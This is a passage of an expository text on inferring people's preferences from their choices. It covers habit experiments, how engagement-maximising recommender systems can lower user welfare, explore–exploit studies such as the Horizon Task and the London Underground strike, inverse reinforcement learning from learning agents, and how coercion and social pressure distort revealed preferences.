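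A different test of habit gave the same result. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward's value the same but made pressing a key counterproductive. During training, a press earned a reward 60 per cent of the time and waiting earned nothing. In the test, waiting earned a reward 90 per cent of the time. In the first of three experiments, 50 students trained four times as much on one key as on another, but in the test they reduced their pressing of both by about the same amount.

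People who keep pressing after devaluation may not be acting out of habit. Someone who is full of popcorn may still want some for later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried to rule this out by using money instead of food and telling 107 students that one of the two outcomes now meant a loss. Most students sharply reduced their presses for that outcome, but 36 changed their behaviour less. These 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies that used food. The correlation in their own data was only 0.32, so misunderstanding need not explain every case. But the devaluation test can identify a habit only if the researcher already knows that the person no longer values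 the outcome, and what people value is what an observer of choices is trying to find out.

Longer training did have an effect in a study outside the laboratory. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave 133 people a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. On the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, players learned that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless, though each visit still cost them a little. According to the fitted model, visits fell by about 88 per cent after short training and by 72 to 77 per cent after long training. However, the average score for how much each person adjusted was almost the same after short and long training.

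Habits may be easier to detect when people have less time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave a practised but outdated response when they had to answer quickly, and corrected it when they had longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that can produce inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude 30 to 50 per cent of participants and had not yet checked whether the task predicts everyday habits.

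Together, these studies suggest that attentive people usually stop doing something once it no longer benefits them. An observer should therefore give less weight to what people do when hurried or distracted in familiar surroundings. But habitual choices are often fast, so an observer who treats speed as a sign of strong preference could give them more weight.

### Earlier preferences and saved effort

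One could reply that habits still reveal preferences, because people usually form them by repeating something that worked. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, points out that habits help people achieve long-term aims, and rejects the older view that they conflict with goals. Someone who values their health may take up running and later go for a run without thinking about it. The habit is then evidence of what the runner valued when it formed.

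This reply works if neither the person's utility nor the options have changed since the habit formed. It fails if the diner got used to soup before a doctor advised eating less salt, or at a time when the canteen served nothing else. The observer can sometimes check by seeing what the person does when the surroundings change. Neal and colleagues review studies in which people who moved house acted more in line with their goals, apparently because they had left the old cues behind.

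A second reply is that habits save effort. Suppose soup is better by 1 unit on 70 days, salad is better by 1 unit on the other 30, and the effort of working out which is better lowers the diner's utility by 0.5 units. Over 100 lunches, thinking every time would gain 30 units and lose 50, so the diner does better to order soup every day without thinking. But an observer who saw 100 orders of soup would greatly overestimate the diner's preference for it. A waiter who could recognise the salad days without troubling the diner could improve 30 lunches by bringing salad.

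If people form habits sensibly to save effort, the habitual option is probably good enough that reconsidering it every time would not be worth the trouble. But they may prefer it only weakly, and on a particular day they may prefer something else. Explaining a habit by the effort it saves also becomes untestable if the observer can assume that thinking takes however much effort would make the behaviour sensible. To explain in this way why the filmgoers ate stale popcorn, the observer would need independent evidence that putting the box down was more trouble than eating popcorn they disliked.

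### Recommender systems and the inversion problem

Habits and impulses matter a great deal for recommender systems, which choose what to show people largely by predicting what they will click on or watch. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The software replaces these with large bags and then orders more and more. It correctly predicts that the owner will eat them, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

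Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to infer a mental state, such as what the owner wants, from data that record only behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew can work out how far away an object is from the time an echo takes to return, but only if they know how fast sound travels in water of that temperature, pressure and salinity. A designer similarly needs a theory of how wants lead to clicks, which more clicks will not provide, although they will improve predictions of future clicks.

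The same problem arises when an AI system learns from experts. To build a program that reads X-rays, developers usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have a better record of what was wrong with the patient. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will reproduce the errors they make when tired.

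### How engagement can rise while utility falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through a feed as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item first. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the person scrolling.

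In the model, while the reflective self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W after subtracting the value of the time. In the second phase, the impulsive self keeps going for another m/(1 − m) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost it W each. If the person opens the app, the averages are therefore

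items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

considered utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m).

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the reflective self wants five items on average. Suppose the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (m) | Items viewed | Considered utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As m rises, the person views more items but benefits less. At m = 5/6, the platform has maximised engagement and the person gains nothing from using it. Beyond that point, opening the app would leave the reflective self worse off, so the person suddenly quits. A platform that measured only session length would have seen steady improvement until then.

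The platform could not have detected the problem from session length alone. If nothing were moreish but the content held the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 8/9, the person would still view nine items on average but would gain 9 units instead of 1.

Engagement can be a poor guide to utility even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose each video takes time worth 1 unit. One clear repair video worth 4 units gives a net gain of 3. A padded series of five videos worth 1.5 units each gives a net gain of only 2.5, but five times the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item.

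In the model, the reflective self's utility counts as the person's real utility. This is a normative assumption, because behaviour alone cannot show what counts as a goal or a mistake. Someone might object that the later videos were fun and that people can regret an evening they enjoyed. Clicks cannot settle that dispute. But a designer who counts every impulse as a preference must conclude that the smart pantry's owner has no problem, which is hard to believe of someone who had been deliberately buying small bags.

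### Evidence from platforms

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped using social media. On average these people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier, although a simple reading of their earlier behaviour would suggest that they had lost something they valued. They may have been using social media on impulse, but they may also have been using it because their friends did.

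In 2022, Agan and other researchers reported an audit that compared Facebook's ranking of posts with what users said they wanted to see. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report that in the United States, Facebook's main feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than those by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When users said which posts they wanted to see, they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

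The researchers attributed the gap to automatic behaviour. They didn't find the same bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people tend to consider more carefully. In a separate laboratory experiment, people using a simplified recommender system seemed to show more bias under time pressure. Users may instead have given the survey answers they thought they should give. That would explain the equal ratings, but not why time pressure made a difference.

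By 2022, some platforms were surveying users about their satisfaction and offering reminders to take a break. In the two-selves model, even a small survey can provide information that clicks cannot. If people view nine items on average but say they wanted five, the extra four imply that m is 0.8. Reminders also provide evidence because they give the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, the content is probably moreish. A platform can also check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. However, minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal, because there would be no unwanted viewing if nobody opened the app.

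A designer can correct for one known influence on behaviour without working out everything a person wants. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones appear further down. Researchers measured this tendency with eye tracking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report that search engines improved once their designers stopped treating every click on a top result as a sign of its quality.

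## Exploration and tastes not yet discovered

The estimate that soup is worth 0.85 units more than salad also depends on the diner already knowing how both taste. But people often explore, choosing an option partly for what they will learn from it. A newcomer to town who keeps trying cafés after finding a decent one may discover a better one, but must go back to it to benefit from the discovery. Psychologists and computer scientists call this the explore–exploit trade-off, where exploiting means using what one already knows. It can mislead an observer who infers tastes from choices, because people who explore sometimes pick the option they expect to like less, and people who explore too little may keep picking an option they would like less than one they have never tried.

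### Choosing the café one expects to like less

Machine learning has a simple rule for balancing the two aims. The chooser gives each option a score, which is its average rating so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the option with the highest score:

score = mean rating + √(ln t / n).

Here t is the total number of visits to all the options, and n is the number of visits to this one. The bonus shrinks as the chooser visits an option and grows slowly while they choose others. Researchers call this an upper-confidence rule because the score is an optimistic guess at how good the option could be.

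Suppose someone has been to Café A ten times and given it an average rating of 6. They have been to Café B once and rated it 5. With t = 11, Café A scores 6 + √((ln 11)/10), or 6.49, and Café B scores 5 + √((ln 11)/1), or 6.55, so the person goes to B even though they expect to like A more.

The person went to B even though A's average rating was a full point higher, because B's bonus was larger than A's by about 1.06. The visit therefore shows only that A's average rating was no more than about 1.06 above B's. An observer who treated the visit as a revealed preference would instead rank B above A.

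If B earns another 5, its score drops to 6.11 and the person returns to A. As long as the ratings stay the same, they go to A 23 times in a row before trying B again. Under this rule, visits to B become rarer but never stop.

The lunch record may have a similar history. Suppose the diner spends the first 50 lunches learning about the two dishes, trying each 25 times, and then chooses soup at 45 of the remaining 50. The total is again 70 soups and 30 salads. With β at 1, the whole record implies a utility difference of 0.85, but the second half alone implies ln(45/5), or about 2.2. An observer who keeps only the totals cannot tell this diner from one who mildly preferred soup from the start.

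### The Horizon Task

Exploration is hard to study in everyday records because people return to what they like and so know least about whatever disappointed them. Someone who then tries a little-known option could be curious, or could have changed their mind about its quality. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) separated these explanations with a game called the Horizon Task.

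Players choose repeatedly between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays more on average, but each payout varies, and the players don't know which machine is better. The experimenters dictate the first four plays. In some games the player tries each machine twice, and in others the player tries one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes either one free choice or six, and knows in advance which it will be. The player has a reason to explore only when there are six choices, because only then can they use what they learn in later plays. Since the first four plays are set the same way whether one or six choices follow, any difference in the first free choice must come from the number of choices still ahead.

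That number made a large difference. In the long games, players picked the machine they had seen only once about half the time, even when its payout had been 8 points lower than the other machine's average. Their choices also became less predictable from the payouts, including in games where they had seen both machines equally often. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 sought more information in the long games, which psychologists call directed exploration, and 28 chose more randomly, which they call random exploration.

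Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism*, repeated the task with the same result. They describe the first free choice with a formula that, in slightly different notation, is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ΔR + kΔI + s) / (√2 σ)]).

ΔR is the left machine's average payout so far minus the right machine's. ΔI is 1 if the left machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the right machine is, and 0 if the player has seen both equally often. k is the player's bonus for information, s is any bias towards the left, and σ is the amount of noise.

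This is the Luce rule with two terms added to utility and β = 1/(√2 σ). Directed exploration raises k, so an observer who leaves it out will overestimate the value of the unfamiliar machine by about 8 points. Random exploration raises σ, which lowers β. An observer who assumes β is the same in both kinds of game will conclude that players care less about points in long games.

Response times can help to separate utility from caution when nobody is exploring, but they do not remove this difficulty. Feng and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the players' choices and response times. The difference in payouts had a weaker effect on how fast evidence built up in the long games than in the short ones, but the decision threshold changed little. An observer who took the rate of build-up as a measure of preference would again infer that points were worth less in the long games, even though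 a point was worth the same in every game.

Subtracting a standard bonus would not correct for exploration, because people differ too much in how they explore. According to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, older adults do less random exploration than younger ones. In the experiments in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people sometimes avoided the options they knew least about, so the bonus can even be negative. Directed and random exploration also appear to depend on different brain processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that using magnetic stimulation to inhibit a region at the front of the brain reduced directed exploration but not random exploration.

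It is unclear which of these choices were mistakes. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* explains that choosing at random can work almost as well as the best possible strategy if the amount of randomness is right. In the Horizon Task, however, an ideal player would never choose randomly. The players may have been using a strategy that works well elsewhere, or paying less attention when a single choice mattered less.

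### The commuters who needed a strike

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records to examine what these commuters did after normal service resumed.

Larcom and colleagues followed 18,113 people who had travelled on the Underground every working morning for four weeks, missing at most one of the two strike days. Of these, 6,946 had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. They compared those who had changed their usual journey during the strike with those who had not. On the last working day in the data, a week after the strike, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher in the first group.

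That figure may be too high, because people who changed their journey during the strike may have been more willing to change it anyway. Comparing commuters by whether the strike closed their usual first or last station avoids this problem and gives a difference of 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the comparison counts people as unaffected if the strike closed only the station where they changed trains. Either way, some commuters had been missing a route they turned out to like better.

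The likely reason is that they had never tried it. The Underground map shows how stations connect but distorts the distances between them, and commuters in areas with more distortion were generally more likely to change their route, as were those whose usual line was slow. Commuters who had to change their route during the strike cut their journeys by only about 20 seconds each way on average, including the great majority who went back to their old route. The new routes may also have been less crowded or more pleasant, which the records would not show.

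Would a sensible commuter have found the better route without a strike? According to the standard theory of search, a person should try a new option whenever the cost of trying it is below

∫ (x − z) dF(x), taken over all x greater than z,

where z is the value of the current option and F describes how good the new one might be. Values below z do not count because the person can always go back. Larcom and colleagues valued a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years at about £380. If commuters had been searching optimally, the cost of trying the best untested route for one morning would therefore have to be more than £380, which is hard to believe.

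The £380 depends on a high estimate of how much commuting time reduces people's well-being. But 40 seconds a day adds up to nearly 12 hours over four years, so even at £10 an hour the trial would have been worth over £100. In the version published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues concluded more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the commuters' behaviour. Commuters may have been too pessimistic about the routes they hadn't tried.

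Larcom and colleagues argue from revealed preference that the new routes were better. All the stations were open again, so a commuter who kept the new route must have preferred it. But by the same argument, this commuter preferred the old route in January. To trust the February choice over the January one, an observer has to assume that the commuter's tastes stayed the same and their beliefs improved. That assumption is plausible here, but it comes from knowing about the strike, not from the list of journeys.

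The strike probably did more than replace one habit with another, because two days is a short time to form a habit and many commuters went on comparing routes afterwards. One commuter had always travelled to Canary Wharf from Sydenham before the strike, but started from Elverson Road during it. After the strike, this commuter switched back and forth between the two stations before settling on Elverson Road.

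### Wrong rankings that last a lifetime

An economist avoided celeriac for years because she expected to dislike it, then tried some and liked it. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018), which she co-wrote, models how often people fail to make this sort of discovery, even when they plan ahead perfectly.

Alice, the person in the model, has fixed tastes but has to learn them by consuming things. Once she has consumed a reasonable amount of a good, she knows her taste for it and never forgets. But each trial uses money she could have spent on something she already knows she likes. Since the possible benefit is limited, some trials are not worth the cost.

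Suppose Alice gets 6 units of utility from soup. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new dish is worth 8 and a four-in-five chance that it is worth 3. Its expected utility is 4, so she expects to lose 2 units today by trying it. If it is worth 8, she will gain 2 units at every later lunch where it is available, which gives an expected gain of 0.4 per lunch. Trying the dish is therefore worthwhile if it will be available at more than five later lunches.

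Now suppose that the dish appears on only one day in 50, and that Alice gives each day 99 per cent of the weight of the day before. Her later gains from trying it have a total expected value of about 0.8, which is less than the 2 units she would give up by trying it, so she never does. If the dish is actually worth 8, she loses 2 units every time she passes it over, and her choices consistently rank soup first.

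Delaney and colleagues show that people are less likely to discover a taste if they are impatient, averse to risk, short-lived or poor, or if the good is expensive, rare, sold only in large quantities or unpromising at first sight. A poor household cannot afford to try many goods it might not like, so its purchases are a worse guide to what it would enjoy than those of a richer household.

Over time, the errors that remain also tend increasingly to be underestimates. Alice will try a dish she overrates and find out, but she may never try one she underrates.

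To test these predictions, Delaney and colleagues ran an online game with 646 people, who earned points they could exchange for money. In each round, participants could buy bread, which was always worth 65 points, or whichever of ten invented fruits was available. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points. Participants started with a guess about each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Once they bought a fruit, they learned its true value.

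After 10 rounds, 26 per cent of participants had tried every fruit worth more than bread, compared with 58 per cent in a version with 20 rounds. But in both versions, about a third of participants had tried every fruit that looked better than bread and still missed at least one that was better. Given their guesses, they had no reason to try the others.

The game cannot show how common undiscovered tastes are in ordinary life, because Delaney and colleagues chose the values and the quality of the guesses. Undiscovered tastes also accounted for only some of the mistakes. In 21 per cent of their choices, participants bought something they already knew was worth less than another item on sale, an error unrelated to learning. Participants with longer games did not explore more in the first round, although Alice would have. The central prediction still held. People changed their minds less often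 in later rounds, although many had not yet found the fruits they would have liked most. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) adds that Alice's choices eventually become stable but may still not match her true preferences.

### Inferring rewards from someone who is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person already knows how to get what they want. This assumption fails for a user of a film recommender who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a program can infer by watching such a person.

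Earlier researchers addressed parts of this problem. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman worked on inferring the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this work and several later projects assumed that a person's way of choosing does not change. In 2019, Lawrence Chan and colleagues modelled someone learning which of several options was best while a robot assisted, but they studied how much the robot could help and did not try to recover the person's rewards.

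In the new model, a learner acts repeatedly and experiences the reward each time, but the observer sees only the actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner, and the observer can recover much more from one than from the other.

The first is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward that the learner would have had by taking the best action every time, minus the reward they actually had:

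regret = T × R(best action) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)],

where T is the number of rounds and aₜ is the action in round t. A learner counts as no-regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With steady ratings, the person choosing between Cafés A and B fits this description, because their visits to B become rarer and rarer.

An observer can find this learner's best action with almost no effort. After each round, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the action the learner just took and 0 to all others, then acts on that estimate, which means copying the learner one round behind. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's regret, so the observer's average loss also shrinks towards zero.

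But the observer cannot recover how much the learner values the other actions. Consider a diner who takes soup at every lunch. The diner has zero regret whether salad is worthless or exactly as good as soup. Whatever value the observer gives to salad, the estimate is badly wrong in every round in at least one of these cases. No method of inference can avoid this, since the diner behaves the same way in both.

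The second learner chooses by the Luce rule, using estimates of the rewards that improve over time. The estimates have to converge on the truth fast enough that the sum of their errors grows more slowly than T. The observer then counts how often the learner has taken each action, works out the share p(a), and calculates

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × [ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all actions],

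plus a constant that makes no difference to comparisons. With two options, the difference between the estimates is ln(p₁/p₂)/β, which is the formula that gave 0.85 for the original lunch record.

This estimate approaches the truth because the early, ill-informed choices make up a shrinking share of the record. For the diner who chose soup and salad equally often for 50 lunches and then chose soup nine times in ten, the true difference in utility is ln 9, or about 2.20, when β is 1.

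| Lunches observed | Soups | Salads | Estimated utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 8,980 | 1,020 | 2.18 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the learner's errors add up to roughly √T, the observer's average error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The observer must know β, and the guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action at least once. It is also weaker for actions the learner seldom takes.

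The second learner reveals the size of their utilities because they never stop taking inferior options. If a diner keeps ordering salad at one lunch in ten, that rate shows how much less they like it than soup. If they became perfectly consistent and always ordered soup, their choices would show that they prefer soup, but not by how much. An observer can therefore learn less about the size of a preference from someone who chooses well than from someone who keeps making mistakes at a known rate.

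Exploration can provide similar evidence if the observer knows exactly how the person explores. When the person in the café example returns to B, they have visited A 33 times and B twice, and the two scores are almost equal. The gap between the average ratings must then be about √(ln 35/2) − √(ln 35/33), or 1.0, which is correct. But if this person gave uncertainty twice as much weight, the same sequence of visits would imply a gap of 2. The weight on uncertainty causes the same problem as β, because behaviour fixes only the ratio between this weight and the utility difference.

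Knowing the best action is enough for some purposes. A recommender that only has to choose tonight's film may not need to measure how much the user prefers thrillers. It needs more information if thrillers cost more, or if none are available and it has to choose between a comedy and a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that identifying only the best action may be of little use in practice, because a designer often wants a reward function that still works when circumstances change.

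Both models also assume that the learner eventually succeeds, but Alice does not. She loses 2 units every time she passes over the dish she would have loved, so her regret grows without limit and she isn't a no-regret learner. An observer who copied her last action would keep serving her soup instead of that dish.

### Waiting until exploration ends

An observer might therefore ignore a person's early choices and rely on later ones. This would work for the diner who tried both dishes for 50 lunches, provided that the observer knew when the experiment had ended. But ten identical journeys in a row look like the choices of someone who has finished exploring, and some of the commuters who made them had not yet found a better route.

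Final choices can help to identify exploration. In the Horizon Task, players with one choice left had nothing to gain from information, so the difference between short and long games measured how much players were exploring. Someone about to leave town for good should likewise go to Café A. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) generalises this idea to choices between pairs, each made up of something to consume now and a menu to choose from later. Suppose a person orders an unfamiliar salad today only if salad will also be on tomorrow's menu. Part of the salad's appeal must then be what they will learn from it. Cooke proves that preferences over such pairs are enough to identify what the person is unsure about and how they learn.

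But a person who no longer has a reason to explore still lacks the knowledge that exploring would have given them. On their last day in town, they will still not go to Café C if they have never tried it and expect it to be bad. An observer can learn more by seeing whether people return to their old choice after a cheap or unavoidable trial of another, such as a free sample or a station closure that forces them to take a different route. Returning is better evidence that they prefer the old choice than never having tried anything else, but only compared with the alternative they tried.

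Relying on late choices carries a further risk when the observer also decides what to offer. If a recommender suggests only thrillers once a user has settled on them, the user loses the easiest way to find out that they would prefer documentaries. Their later choices will then fit the recommender's estimate more and more closely, whether or not the estimate was right.

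## Threats, social pressure and need

People who know exactly what they like may still choose something else because another person has made their preferred option worse. For example, a gunman demands a woman's wallet, and she hands it over. An observer who notes only that she could have kept the wallet but gave it away will infer that she preferred to give it away.

Suppose a woman hands her wallet to a gunman, and an observer concludes that she would rather give it away than keep it. The observer has described her options wrongly. Before the gunman appeared, she could walk home with the wallet or give it away and walk home without it. His threat replaced the first option with keeping the wallet and getting shot. By handing it over, she ranked her life above her wallet, as almost anyone would. Her choice is no evidence of how she ranks the two options she had before the threat.

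In the equation action = R(u, b, M), a real gun changes M, the menu. A toy gun produces the same action by changing only b, the victim's beliefs. In his influential 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick required only that the victim find the threat credible. As with Sam's wasabi, the observer has to judge the choice by what the victim believed.

Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes coercion by threat from coercion by physical force, such as pushing people to the floor or locking them up. When guards drag someone out of a room, that person does not act, so the movement is no better a guide to their utility than a reflex. Threats are more misleading because the victim does choose, and usually chooses sensibly.

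### Threats, offers and baselines

An employer who offers wages for work also changes what happens if someone says yes or no, but few people would call this a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* explains the difference by splitting each proposal into two conditional statements. The robber will harm the woman if she keeps her wallet and leave her alone if she hands it over. A travel agent will provide a holiday if the customer pays and won't otherwise. One then compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which Nozick called the normal or expected course of events. The robber has made a threat because being harmed is worse than an ordinary walk home, while the travel agent has made an offer because people normally go without a free holiday.

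The difficulty is that "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

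This answer is awkward for anyone trying to infer preferences, because it uses a preference to classify the choice. Alan Wertheimer avoided this circularity by using a moral baseline. In his view, a threat coerces someone if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The observer then needs a moral theory before interpreting the behaviour. Kiener describes rival accounts that need no moral judgement. Under these accounts, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even if the threat is justified.

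An observer who only wants to rank options can mostly ignore this dispute, because a person who accepts has ranked that outcome above the outcome of refusing, whether the proposal was a threat or an offer. The baseline matters when the observer asks whether the person benefited. Suppose the woman values walking home with the wallet at 0, walking home without it at −1, and getting shot at −1,000. Handing over the wallet makes her 999 units better off than refusing, but 1 unit worse off than if she had never met the gunman. Her choice is evidence only about how handing over the wallet compares with refusing.

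### Need without a threatener

Sometimes circumstances, rather than another person, make the alternatives worse. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. He writes that nobody does this for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save the crew. He calls such acts mixed, though closer to voluntary than involuntary. As in the wallet example, the choice shows that the sailors rank their lives above the cargo, but they may still have valued the cargo highly.

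Philosophers disagree about whether need can make a choice coerced. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island who accepts work for very low pay. If the employer has prevented the person from leaving, for instance by stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman considers the job offer coercive. If the employer had no part in the person's poverty, Zimmerman thinks the offer may be exploitative but not coercive. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg considered this offer coercive even though the millionaire did not cause her situation.

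In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti focuses on the chooser's options rather than on the person making the offer. In her view, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being. Her account remains controversial, and *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022) criticises the way she uses it against free-market libertarians. But these disputes are mostly about responsibility and blame. People who disagree about whether the islander acted voluntarily can still agree that the islander prefers the job to starving.

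In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) describes Janet, who takes a job at the imaginary Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children. He thinks choices made under this kind of pressure should count for less when economists measure welfare or recommender systems learn what people want. But Janet also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman would look at how she searched for the job before deciding whether to count her choice.

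People find their options by paying attention to certain things, such as price when they shop or honesty when they talk to friends. Some of this attention is only a means to an end. Drivers watch the road to avoid crashing, and most would gladly let a clone do it for them. A woman who regards honesty as part of friendship would not want a clone to be honest with her friends for her. Edelman calls only the second kind of attention a value. If Janet had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have considered many different options, and taking the job would express her values. If she had been looking for any job that would feed her family, she would have considered a narrower range, and Edelman would leave her choice out. Companies could then no longer gain credit by forcing people into choices.

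One reply is that Janet still ranks the job above her real alternatives. An official who ignored her choice and closed the company would leave her with no income. The proposal may also discard evidence about what people care about most. Janet's search for food and the driver's attention to the road are both means to an end by Edelman's test, but few things matter more to Janet than feeding her children, or to the driver than staying alive.

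Another worry is paternalism, since somebody has to decide which of Janet's choices count. Edelman agrees that people know best about their own lives, and his method relies on interviews in which they explain their values. But he accepts that these interviews require more self-knowledge and eloquence than a purchase does, and that their results are harder to verify. His suggestion to also ask people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different seems more promising. The observer can then record both that she prefers the job to hunger and that she would prefer a different set of options.

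### Separating a sanction from a taste

Social pressure is usually milder than a gun or an empty cupboard, so an observer can more easily overlook it. A simple formula describes its effect:

observed utility = own utility − sanction.

The sanction is whatever the person expects to suffer for choosing the option, such as teasing, disapproval or guilt. Imagine that the diner eats with colleagues who tease anyone who orders salad, and that the teasing lowers the utility of salad by 1.5 units. The lunch record then implies that

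0.85 = u(soup) − [u(salad) − 1.5],

which makes u(soup) − u(salad) equal to −0.65. The diner actually prefers salad. By the Luce rule with β at 1, they would choose soup with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.65)), or about 34 times in 100, if nobody teased them.

An observer cannot tell from the record of 70 soups and 30 salads how large the sanction is, or even whether there is one. Nor can the observer distinguish a sanction of 1.5 on salad from a reward of 1.5 for soup, because both change the difference between the dishes by the same amount. Yet the diner would want to escape the sanction and keep the reward. To separate taste from pressure, the observer needs the pressure to vary while the taste stays the same. If each colleague at the table adds 0.5 to the sanction, the diner's choices change as follows.

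| Colleagues at the table | Sanction on salad | Soups in 100 lunches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 46 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 70 |

Someone who sees the diner eat both alone and with three colleagues can work out the taste and the sanction. If they see only lunches with two or three colleagues, they learn that the third adds 0.5 to the sanction, but have to guess how much the first two add. If the first colleague adds more than the third, assuming that each adds 0.5 underestimates how much the diner likes salad.

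The comparison can also fail if the diner chooses when to have company. If she joins the others only when she wants soup, she will order more soup in company even if nobody teases her. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the pressure at random.

### Avoiding a charity collector

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier studied door-to-door fundraising. In 2008, their student solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting for either a well-liked local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that most residents did not know. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want a visit.

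If people enjoy giving, a flyer warning them of the visit should make them more likely to be at home, and adding a box to tick to decline the visit should make no difference. If they give because they dislike saying no, the flyer should make them avoid the visit, especially if they need only tick a box. About 41 per cent of households opened the door without warning. The share was 9 per cent lower with a flyer and 23 per cent lower with a flyer and a box. The plain flyer did not change the share of households that gave, perhaps because some keen donors stayed in while some reluctant ones went out. The box reduced giving by 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the research centre, and nearly all the decline was in gifts of $10 or less.

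The evidence on opening the door is stronger than the evidence on giving. Before any adjustment, 7.9 per cent of households gave to the hospital after receiving the flyer with the box, compared with 6.8 per cent of those that received no flyer. The decline in giving appears only after the analysis adjusts for differences between solicitors, days and towns. Even then, chance could explain the result for the hospital alone, though it is less likely to explain the result for both charities together.

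DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. A flyer might make a charity look less worthy, but it is not obvious why that would discourage only small gifts. People might also want to give without spending time talking to a solicitor, but then some should have donated by post or online, and only one household did.

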